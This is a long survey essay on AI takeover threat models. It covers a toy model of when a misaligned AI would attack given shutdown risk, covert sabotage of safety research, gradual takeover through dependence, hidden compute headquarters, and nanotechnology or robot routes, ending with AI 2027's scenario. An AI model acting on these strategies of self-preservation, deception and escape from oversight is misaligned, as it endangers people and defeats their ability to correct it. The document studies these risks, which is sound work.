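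Finally, an AI might turn on its developers without trying to take over the world. Sotala suggests that it might only want more autonomy, or a position from which it could resist takeover attempts by stronger AIs. It might also threaten limited harm to get more resources. Sotala thinks this is more likely if nobody can trace the AI, if allies protect it, or if it controls an organisation that people can't attack without hurting many bystanders. It might also be more likely if stronger AIs are already causing trouble, because the weaker one could hope that nobody would bother to retaliate.

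The AI's goals also affect how capable it has to be before an attack makes sense. An AI with a narrow goal that has nothing to do with people might accept any number of deaths. One that cares about the happiness of people now alive would have to find a gentler way of taking control, which probably takes more skill. Sotala lists irrationality among both the factors that make an attack more likely and those that make it less likely, which limits how well the rule can predict what a real system would do.

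### A small model of when to act

A simple model shows how these reasons fit together. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the authors above. Let success be worth 1 to the AI and failure 0, and let

- p be its chance of success if it tries now,
- q its chance of success if it tries later,
- s the chance that it will still be able to try later, and
- c the value of cooperating for good.

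Trying now is worth p. Waiting is worth s × q, because the AI has to last until later and then succeed. So it acts now if

p > c and p > s × q.

Suppose q is 0.9 but s is only 0.1, because the developers are about to replace the system. Waiting is then worth 0.09. An AI with p = 0.1 acts now as long as c is below 0.1, even though it expects to fail nine times out of ten and would be very likely to win later if it were not replaced first.

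Now suppose that s is 0.95 and everything else stays the same. Waiting is worth 0.855. The AI with p = 0.1 waits, and it would wait even if p were 0.8. This is Bostrom's patient AI. If c were 0.9, it would do neither and would cooperate for good. (Whether cooperation could be worth that much depends largely on whether trade would pay better than conquest.)

An AI could also face this choice again every month. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that it would weigh the decay of its goals against its improving chances. Suppose there is a 10% risk each month that somebody replaces it. If its chance of success will rise from 10% to 12% by next month, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 12% = 10.8% chance, so it waits. If its chance will rise from 50% to 52%, waiting gives it only a 46.8% chance, so it acts, unless it expects a much bigger jump later. The decision depends on how fast its chances are improving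 compared with the risk of losing them, so a strong AI that has stopped improving may act sooner than a weak one that is improving quickly.

Quick progress in the field doesn't necessarily make an AI willing to wait, because developers often improve AI by training a new model, which gets the better odds while the old model loses its chance. Whether the old model minds depends on whose goals the successor has. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers several ways an early misaligned AI might benefit from its successor: the two might happen to share goals, the successor might reward it for its help, or it might secretly shape the successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that any of these would work reliably, but even a small hope of benefiting can change the AI's decision. If the AI in the first example values being replaced at 0.1 instead of 0, waiting is worth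 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and it no longer acts at p = 0.1.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the pressure from the threat of shutdown more formally. An AI receives one unit of reward at every step while it is running, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus a one-off penalty, so it is the better option if the penalty is below about 49. With no risk of shutdown, cooperating would be worth 100 units and seizing control would never be the better option.

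Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, which is a large assumption for a weak AI. If failure meant shutdown, the AI in this example would need about a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. If the risk of shutdown were 10% at each step, cooperating would be worth only about 9 units, and a 9% chance of success would be enough. So an AI could rationally gamble on poor odds, but only if it thought it was in serious danger.

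An AI may also have better options than gambling on a takeover. Redwood Research imagines an AI called CoCo-Q that wants to take power but knows it has no reasonable chance. It does most of its work properly and occasionally sabotages safety research when it is unlikely to get caught. It finds several security holes, but none leads to a plan worth the risk. It never attempts a takeover, though a more capable successor later does. In the terms of the small model, quiet sabotage is an alternative to both fighting and cooperating, and it makes an open attempt less attractive.

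Because such an AI is weak, a small offer can also be enough to win its cooperation. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. In the small model, a deal that people are certain to keep only has to be worth more than 0.01 to beat that gamble. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their word, the offer has to be worth more than 0.02. Shulman had also suggested building AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy and making credible commitments to them. The hard part is making the promise believable, since today's courts won't enforce a contract for an AI.

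An early AI also might not calculate this carefully. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait*, one commenter expected some systems to break out early and others to hold back, whether or not that was rational. Another replied that an AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational, and that the reckless attempts would come from weaker systems.

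### What a failed attempt would do

An AI that acts with a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1) will usually fail. This is better for humanity than an AI that waits until it can hardly lose, but the risk also depends on how many AIs try. If ten such AIs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Sotala makes the same point about defence in general, saying that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, though, because people would tighten security after the first.

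A failed attempt could also be a useful warning, because it would give people direct evidence that something is wrong with the AI's goals. Bostrom's AI gives no such warning, and neither does CoCo-Q, whose developers never discover that it is misaligned and so are less careful with its successor. After a failed attempt, governments that had ignored the problem might start to cooperate, which would make it harder for more patient AIs to win. But people would have to recognise the warning. If investigators blamed a software fault, they might conclude, as in Bostrom's story of the driverless trucks, that the answer is a smarter system.

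The warning may itself be a catastrophe. Sotala's desperate AIs lose, but only after doing catastrophic damage, and the plans Sotala imagines for them could kill hundreds of millions of people. Such a disaster could also lead to what Sotala, following Bostrom and others, calls *global turbulence*, in which institutions come under strain and long-term planning becomes harder. The next AI to get out of control would then face a weaker humanity, and might even gain the decisive advantage that the first one never had.

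Whether a failed attempt makes the next one more or less dangerous probably depends on how much damage it does. If an AI gets caught copying itself out of a data centre, people learn a lot with almost no harm done. If it kills fifty million people, nobody will doubt the danger, but governments may be struggling to maintain food and power supplies while they respond. The attempts people see will also come disproportionately from impatient AIs, so stopping several of them would be little evidence about whether a more patient one was still waiting.

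## From 2019: Gaining control by providing services people depend on

An AI that waits must somehow get from a weak position to a strong one. In Bostrom's scenario, it does this in secret, after becoming far more intelligent than its makers. It might also do this openly and with only human-level ability, because it does good work and people keep giving it more to run. Sotala's "gradual takeover" is roughly this scenario, and several other writers have worked on the details.

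### From useful work to control

The route has five steps:

1. A human-level system does some job well and cheaply.
2. Its owners give it more of the job, and then the authority to make decisions without asking.
3. The people who used to do the job retire or move on, nobody trains replacements, and the old equipment falls out of use.
4. Switching the system off would now do so much damage that nobody is willing to do it.
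5. The system, if it is misaligned, starts to act against people.

An electricity company, say, brings in an AI to suggest which power stations to run. Sixty engineers check its suggestions, which are nearly always right, so after a year or two the company lets it give the instructions itself. Ten years later, six engineers remain. None has ever balanced the grid by hand, and the old control software no longer runs on any machine in the building. If one of the six then notices something worrying in the AI's logs, the company can't switch the AI off without blacking out the region for weeks.

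Nothing in the first four steps requires the AI to misbehave, or even to have a plan. A misaligned system and a well-intentioned one would look the same all the way to step 4, and the people in charge would be making sensible decisions at each point. (A society could also lose control like this without any AI ever intending it, which is a separate worry.)

Step 4 depends on how two harms compare. Let m be the probability, in the operators' view, that the system is misaligned, H the harm it would then do if left running, and D the damage from switching it off. They should switch it off if m × H > D, which means m > D / H. Suppose H is 100. Early on, D might be 1, so any suspicion above 1% is enough. Once D has risen to 50, they have to be more than 50% sure that the system is misaligned, and years of good behaviour have given them very little evidence that it is.

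H would rise too, because a system that runs more things can do more damage. If H rose to 1,000, a 5% suspicion would be enough again. But the operators may not count all of H. They would be blamed for a blackout that would start tonight in their own city, while the harm from a takeover is uncertain and would fall on everybody.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano gave two reasons why people could not take back work they had delegated to AI systems on a huge scale. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying. He imagined 100 billion AI "employees", so that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose taking the work back.

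These reasons give the AI quite different kinds of power. When people have no alternative to the AI, they are like an employer facing a strike. The AI can demand a lot, but it also needs the electricity, and probably the people who repair the power lines, so it can't carry out its worst threats without hurting itself. Being able to stop people is much closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The AI in the example has only the first kind of power, because a sufficiently worried government could accept the blackouts and send soldiers into the data centre. To gain control of the world this way, the AI would have to do the soldiers' work too, or find a way around them, such as building its own weapons.

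### A failure everywhere at once

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) set out an influential version of this route. Christiano thought failure would probably involve many AI systems that people had already put to work across the economy. The essay starts by rejecting the usual picture, in which one powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

Developers train AI by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that wants influence will also perform well, because good performance is how it gets influence. So training could produce such systems without anyone asking for them. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few match what its developers want. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so it might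 settle on roughly the right behaviour before the systems are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more, and look as harmless as possible. Occasionally one goes badly wrong. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when people try to decommission it. People deal with these cases one at a time.

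Eventually, though, society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, a system has reason to behave well, because people would probably shut it down and carry on without it if it misbehaved. Once society can no longer recover, there may be nobody able to restore order after a failure, and the system does better by securing influence over whatever comes next.

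Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock. Their failures would worsen the crisis and push other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, causing those to fail too. Frightened people would make things worse. This might look like an ordinary breakdown of a complicated society, but afterwards the world would still contain many capable influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of.

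The systems don't need to conspire, just as depositors don't need to organise a bank run. Each depositor withdraws money because the others are likely to. But each system has to judge when to act, and one that acts too soon gives people a warning. Christiano worries, though, that people may be good at catching small failures early, and so might never see a medium-sized one before the failure they can't recover from.

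How bad this is depends on how correlated the systems' failures are. Dung and Mai make this point about safety techniques, where several layers of protection help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a country has three AI systems that can each run its grid, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If half of each system's 10% comes from a flaw that all three share, the chance is about 5%, fifty times higher.

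Christiano also described a quieter ending. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies become more automated, leaders may one day find that they have authority only on paper. A general might give an order that the systems don't carry out, and any attempt to respond would have to go through the same systems.

One commenter under the essay complained that readers were missing the role of force in these stories. A *Vox* article had presented the machines as mainly good at persuasion. The commenter argued that by this stage any army worth having would consist of robots, so a conflict with AI would pit people against military force they could not overcome. If so, the argument depends heavily on armies being automated.

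By Carlsmith's definition, the AI systems collectively have a decisive strategic advantage once a joint attempt to take control would succeed, so this isn't really a way for them to win without one. Unusually, they can gain that advantage without any system being ahead of the others or becoming more capable. In the electricity example, the AI's position improves when the last engineer who could run the grid by hand retires.

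### Many services and no agent behind them

In the same year, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a very different world, full of AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that researchers had been imagining advanced AI as a mind with goals, when AI development mostly produces systems that perform tasks. One service translates documents, another designs engine parts, and others develop new services. Together they might eventually do every task at a superhuman level, including AI research, without there being a single agent with goals.

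Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system could draw on enormous knowledge of the world and translate better than any human, but its task would still be limited to translating the text it was given.

If Drexler is right, this route to control fails at several points. A system of many agents doesn't have to behave like a single agent, even if each part pursues its own task very well. Developers can set services to compete with each other and check each other's work, and Drexler thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Competition also doesn't put much pressure on people to hand over strategic decisions. There is a strong case for automating missile defence, which has to react in seconds, but people usually have time to discuss whether to go to war. They might therefore delegate a vast number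 of tasks and still make the most important decisions themselves.

Drexler didn't claim this world would be safe. The same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent or give bad actors more power. He also thought that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services needed further study.

Christiano meant his argument to cover this kind of world too. He thought the danger was the same whether the reasoning happened inside one computer or across a messy economy of interacting systems, and that the economy would give influence-seekers more openings. He and Drexler disagree mainly about whether the parts would have aims beyond their tasks, rather than about one AI versus many. Drexler thinks developers have little reason to build systems with such aims, and Christiano thinks training may produce them anyway.

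Drexler's 2019 report argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services, but companies now sell them and customers want them. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that users built 100,000 custom agents in about six months on the US military's internal AI platform alone. Most such agents presumably do limited jobs, much as Drexler expected, but they run on a handful of general models from a few companies. Two services that look separate to their customers may be copies of the same system with the same flaws, which would make them much less useful as checks on each other.

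### How many copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a writer on AI risk, argues that AIs acting together could defeat humanity even if each one was no cleverer than a skilled person working remotely. The essay sets aside the question of why they would act together, and assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

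The argument depends on how much cheaper it is to run an AI than to train it. A developer that has just trained a human-level system owns, or at least rents, the computers that trained it, and can use them to run copies. If C is the number of calculations used in training and r the number per second needed to run one copy, then

copies running for a year = C / (r × 31.5 million),

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky took C as 10^30 and r as 10^14, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Dividing one by the other gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. It is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

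These inputs are very uncertain, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change:

| Calculations used in training | Calculations per second for one copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| 10^28 | 10^15 | 317,000 |
| 10^26 | 10^15 | 3,200 |

The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run one copy. If training takes a hundredth of the computing Karnofsky assumed and running a copy takes ten times as much, the population of copies falls from the size of the United States to that of a medium-sized city. That many copies would still make a large organisation, but nobody would expect it to beat the world by numbers alone.

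Two adjustments push the other way. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 2,000 for a person in a full-time job, so 317 million copies do the work of about 1.4 billion people. And if the training run took only four months, the same computers could run three times as many copies at once, since they get through the training total three times a year. (All of this assumes that computers are as efficient at running copies as at training, which may be optimistic.)

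Karnofsky regarded the first population as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or research how to run more copies on the same hardware, and could soon number in the billions.

Even 10,000 copies, about 30,000 times fewer than in Karnofsky's example, could do a lot of work. If each spent 100 hours on the same problem, they would work a million hours in total, which would take one person working full-time 500 years.

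Karnofsky recognised that the AIs' numbers alone wouldn't decide who won, because most of the copies would run in a few big data centres, which people could attack if they realised what was happening. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers without anyone shutting them down. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting it for them, or fool the company that runs them into thinking its servers were busy with profitable work. If they already operated a lot of drones, they could perhaps defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters was strong enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

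Until then, Karnofsky expects the AIs to mostly behave. He compares them to a population that is ready to revolt but avoids doomed attacks on its government until it sees a real chance. Meanwhile, people keep adding more AIs because they are useful. He thinks using very few AIs wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped AI would then find plenty of spare computing power and little competition for it.

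The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Three hundred million copies could not act as a single force if they didn't trust each other. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), describes AI agents as remarkably good at sharing information with other bots, but sharing information takes much less trust than relying on another AI for survival. It may also be hard for AIs to gain that trust without helping people, because a method that let one AI verify another's intentions would probably let the developers verify them too.

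### Relying on AI for defence

A company can keep its engineers and its old software, at some expense, but countries may not have this choice in defence. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, says that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars.

Cotra's first example is software, where AI can now find so many security holes that developers need AI to fix them fast enough. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that AI commits at high speed, and people may need it to filter out propaganda that would otherwise persuade them of almost anything. If cheap drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, keeping murder under control may require AI surveillance and police drones. Cotra expects that every country's military would eventually depend entirely on AI to protect the country from all the others.

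This makes step 3 of the route much harder to avoid. In the electricity example, the fallback disappears because nobody pays to maintain it, but in Cotra's argument, a country could maintain its fallback perfectly and it could still become inadequate. A team of excellent human programmers who fix a few security holes a day can't keep up if attackers are finding thousands.

It also puts AI in charge of military force, whereas an AI running an electricity system has power only because it can stop working, as strikers do. Developers will probably train the AIs of rival armies in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks this training could easily give the AIs reasons to undermine human control. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments even with different goals.

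Cotra also worries about depending on a single company. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other, but in a fast takeoff, even a lead that small could make the other companies' systems useless against the leader's. Cotra says people might have to rely entirely on Claude (Anthropic's AI) to protect themselves from Claude. The army and the police would depend on one supplier, and they would be full of double agents if its AI were loyal to someone else.

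Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help more against one company's secret instructions than against a flaw that all the providers share because they train their models in similar ways. Cotra also notes that keeping several companies evenly matched makes the race tighter, so each has less time to make its systems safe.

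Cotra's argument depends most on the word "wholly". An army that needs AI to shoot down drones, and would lose badly without it, might still have tanks, rifles and officers who take orders from a human general. Those would be of limited use against a foreign army with better AI, but they might be enough to retake a data centre.

### Whether armies would hand over enough

In another of Cotra's posts, a swarm of rogue agents gains control of an AI company and can then seize hard power, the ability to compel people by physical force, because armies depend on the company's systems. Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army aviation company and now works at the research group GovAI, responds to this post in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He doubts that armies would ever become that dependent, and thinks there are three ways to get hard power: take over existing weapons, build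 new ones, or convince armies not to fight.

Most of the vital-services argument concerns existing weapons, which would be very hard to take. The US military has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People guard and operate this equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and drones. He thought AI agents could have disabled almost none of that, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The "AI-enabled" drones now in use mostly have human pilots, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

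Militaries are also slow to change. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight kinds of barrier, including technical problems, bureaucracy and the time it takes to train soldiers. The Army spent twelve years replacing its fitness test. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a warship delayed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

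Finally, Steckler argues that the steps compound. A determined superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but a takeover requires it to overcome them all.

Physical security rules out seizing today's arsenal over the internet, but armies are under pressure to change that arsenal. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. A drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can make its own decisions, and Steckler accepts that onboard AI would make drones much harder to jam. Unreliable connections therefore give armies a reason to put AI inside weapons, even though they now help keep it out.

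But an AI inside a jammed drone would also be out of reach of other AIs, so a rogue system elsewhere couldn't order it to switch sides. The drone's own AI would have to be misaligned from the start and recognise the right moment without a signal. This makes a correlated failure harder but doesn't rule it out.

Armies also depend on much besides weapons. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents for logistics, maintenance and cyberattacks within a few years. An AI that controlled fuel deliveries could decide which tanks had fuel, even though it couldn't fire their guns. But it would probably cause only delay and confusion while soldiers went back to paper and telephones.

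Control of information may matter more. An official whom Steckler cites said that the US targeting system Maven went from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and then to 5,000 with Claude added, or one every 17 seconds. Human commanders still give the orders, but at that speed they can check very little of the information behind them. A misaligned AI in this position could get a lot of people killed without controlling any weapons. Steckler himself considers poorly controlled military AI a large-scale danger, though well short of takeover, and thinks safety advocates should concentrate on it.

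Slow adoption mostly causes delay. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the US lags in military AI because of its institutions, not its technology, and institutions can change. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve a new drone, and now sometimes takes two weeks. CNAS reports that the Pentagon's AI platform reached 1.7 million users in about six months, though the report's author works for Google, one of the platform's suppliers, and giving staff a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding an air force. War on the Rocks says the Pentagon has cleared many barriers to adoption in 18 months, but warns that use could remain confined to a few offices. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at CNAS, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the need for speed will push humans out of military decisions, but that this will take decades.

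The compounding argument lowers the estimated probability of this route, but how much depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose four things have to happen, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, all four happen 0.8% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war, which would raise the chance of each step to 80%, compared with 17.5% in peacetime. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but all four now happen about 8% of the time. Steckler's Carnegie study gives some reason to expect this pattern, since it finds that total war with a country such as China would lower most of the barriers, though not all. Mass production of autonomous drones, for example, would need parts that only China makes at present, and a war might be over before anyone had built the factories.

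Whether a delay in adoption blocks this route depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts twenty years, an army that needs fifteen years to adopt AI will still end up dependent on it, and the delay only gives people more time to notice the danger. If takeoff lasts one year, AI will be superintelligent while the army is still running its first trials, and it would need some way to overpower an army that does not depend on it.

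## From 2022: Gaining control through nanotechnology or robot industry

An AI that can't take over existing armies might try to build something that can defeat them. The best-known argument of this kind, from 2022, relies on nanotechnology, meaning machinery on the scale of molecules. Other scenarios rely on robots and factories, which need no scientific breakthrough but take much longer to build and are very hard to hide.

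### What Drexler meant by molecular manufacturing

Long before he wrote about AI services, K. Eric Drexler was known for the idea of *molecular manufacturing*, which he described for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary factories cut, melt and mould material without controlling where individual atoms end up. Drexler proposed machines smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, so that each chemical bond forms where the design calls for it. Enough of these machines working in parallel could build objects large enough to pick up.

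The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that wants to develop such a system, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity, cooling and a simple raw material such as natural gas or propane to make products from a diamond-like material called *diamondoid*, with every atom in its intended place.

For an AI that wants power, the most useful product of such a factory would be another factory. Suppose one gram of machinery can copy itself in a day. The time it needs to grow is

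time = doubling time × log₂(final mass / starting mass),

so it would reach a million tonnes in about 40 days. After 20 days it would weigh about a tonne and still fit in a garage. (Energy and raw materials would slow it down at some point, but an AI might need far less than a million tonnes.)

The factory would also need no human labour, such as miners, machinists or truck drivers, so an AI that had one could arm itself in secret and faster than governments could respond. If the technology worked as Drexler imagined, the factory would probably give the AI a decisive strategic advantage even by Bostrom's demanding definition, because the AI could destroy its opponents and still have an industry afterwards.

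### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. His two objections became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A machine would need many tiny manipulators to control a reaction completely, but they would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. Atoms would also stick to the manipulators instead of going where the machine tried to put them.

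Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up single atoms with fingers. His machines would guide molecules into position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can build things to specification.

In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley drew a different lesson from the ribosome. He argued that controlling a reaction with such precision requires "something very much like an enzyme", a phrase that *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes. Enzymes mostly work in water, and Smalley thought this ruled out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler answered that machines which position molecules mechanically would need neither enzymes nor water. Neither persuaded the other. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded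 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and that experiments would be needed to find out.

Some molecular machinery is obviously possible, because living things are full of it. The dispute is over whether dry, diamond-like machinery that can make almost anything is possible too. An AI that could engineer only the biological kind might still do enormous damage. But what it built would be closer to a disease than to an industry, and it would still need people to run its power stations.

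### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) used nanotechnology to illustrate his broader view that a sufficiently intelligent system with a decent connection to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure and then overpowering people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.)

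In his example, the AI gets onto the internet, orders biological ingredients from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone to combine them without knowing they are working for an AI. This produces a primitive molecular factory, which builds better machinery that copies itself, spreads around the world and kills everybody at the same moment. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the design, which the AI works out by thinking, so it needs human help for perhaps an afternoon.

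*AGI Ruin*, a version of Yudkowsky's list on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, presents this plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He thinks it could do at least this well and would probably think of something better, but he isn't predicting that it would follow this exact plan. If nobody can build diamondoid machinery, the example no longer shows that an AI could win, though it may still have other ways to do so.

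Yudkowsky also notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says he hears this less often since DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did so. That is a fair point about how badly people judge what AI will find hard. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no comparable data exists for nanofactories. The plan also requires getting from proteins to diamond-like machinery, the step Smalley thought impossible.

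### Missing experiments

titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, looked into how far anyone had got with this step. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, and who consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. Researchers had produced a fair amount of theory and simulation, but very little of it had led to anything in a laboratory. They could push individual atoms around on some surfaces under carefully controlled conditions. Nobody had built even a simple diamond structure piece by piece, let alone a machine that could copy itself. titotal thought it unlikely that an AI could invent the technology quickly.

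Human progress on the technology has been slow, so an AI would have to make many discoveries that no human has made, and it could not make all of them by thinking alone. Calculating exactly how electrons behave is infeasible for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations and need experiments to find out where these go wrong. The slow progress doesn't prove that the technology is impossible, or even that an AI would develop it slowly, because few people worked on it and they had little money.

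Yudkowsky answers that a smarter mind needs less evidence. He points out that each yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by likelihood. An ideal reasoner could therefore pick one design out of 2^n with n well-chosen tests. Finding one in about a million would take 20 tests, or five months at one test a week. But if the AI's theory were so poor that each test showed only whether one particular design works, it would need about 500,000 tests on average, which would take nearly ten years even with a thousand laboratories working in parallel. Trial and error might therefore be a minor delay or make a secret project hopeless, depending on how good the AI's theory is before it starts.

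Yudkowsky's list also contains a tension. He stresses that people must get alignment right on their first critical try, because an AI that can kill everyone leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. He adds that an AI on our side would not get a thousand failed tries at a world-changing task, because people would notice. A hostile AI would have the same problem, since it would have to get an untested technology to work without a failure that gives it away, while relying on helpers who don't know what they are helping to build. An AI much smarter than any human might manage this. A human-level system probably could not, unless its developers had asked it to work on nanotechnology and given it a laboratory.

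In a reply to commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal said the essay examined only one proposed method and was not meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. An AI could still look for another way to do without people.

### Robots instead of nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI can outlive the people who run its power stations because molecular factories replace all human industry. In 2023, some writers on AI risk pointed out that robots could also replace human industry. To outlast humanity, an AI needs machines, not necessarily microscopic ones, that can supply it with power, repair its computers and eventually build more machines and computers.

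An AI might not need a complete industry on the first day without people. Solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years, and there would be plenty of abandoned cars, tools and spare parts. Computer chips are the hardest part, since a modern chip factory depends on a huge network of specialised suppliers. An AI could use slower, simpler ways of making chips that companies reject as too expensive, but it would have to get them working before its existing chips wore out. Robots built from scrap would tend to be worse than the robots that built them, so a handful of robots probably couldn't rebuild an economy. A thousand good ones would give the AI a better chance. An AI that wanted to be confident of surviving would wait until robots did most of the work.

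Gaining control through a robot industry requires an industrial build-up instead of a scientific breakthrough. If Smalley was right, no amount of intelligence will produce a diamondoid nanofactory. Robots, mines, solar panels and chip factories already exist, so the question is how many the AI can get and how soon. Even a human-level system could contribute by managing a warehouse or helping to design a better robot arm.

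On the other hand, an AI that relies on a robot industry loses the secrecy and speed that made nanotechnology attractive. Robot factories are easy to see, and an air force can bomb them. An AI might try to hide its industry underground in a country it secretly rules through a human figurehead, but an industry that could replace the world's would be extremely hard to hide.

A misaligned AI could more simply let people pay for the factories, in which case it would have to hide only its goals. Robots that do useful work make money for their owners, who buy more of them. Eventually the robot sector can outbid everyone else for land, electricity, lobbyists and security guards. When it needs land where people live, they may experience this more as an eviction than as a war.

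### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario of this kind in great detail in *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, called "race", a misaligned AI cooperates for more than two years while people help it build a robot economy. The dates were not firm predictions, and the authors' median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so OpenBrain's oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The model then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the overriding goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

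In AI 2027, Agent-5 is starting to advise senior officials by December 2027. It could plausibly attempt a coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it keeps cooperating. It gains influence by giving excellent advice, trading favours and lobbying. AI 2027 deliberately avoids relying on superhuman persuasion, and suggests that this part of the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

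In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's own AI, which is also misaligned, makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production without regulatory obstacles. People who have lost their jobs move in for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

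In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both nations. Most people live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows they would lose a fight against the AIs, but each week without conflict makes a fight seem less likely. Early in 2030 the robot economy runs out of room. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and builds around them for about three months. Then it kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

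This scenario is Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that most of the preparation happens in public. By late 2029, Consensus-1 has a decisive strategic advantage by both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's definitions, but it still waits. It has no rival left and nobody is about to retrain it, so it loses little by waiting and makes its victory more certain.

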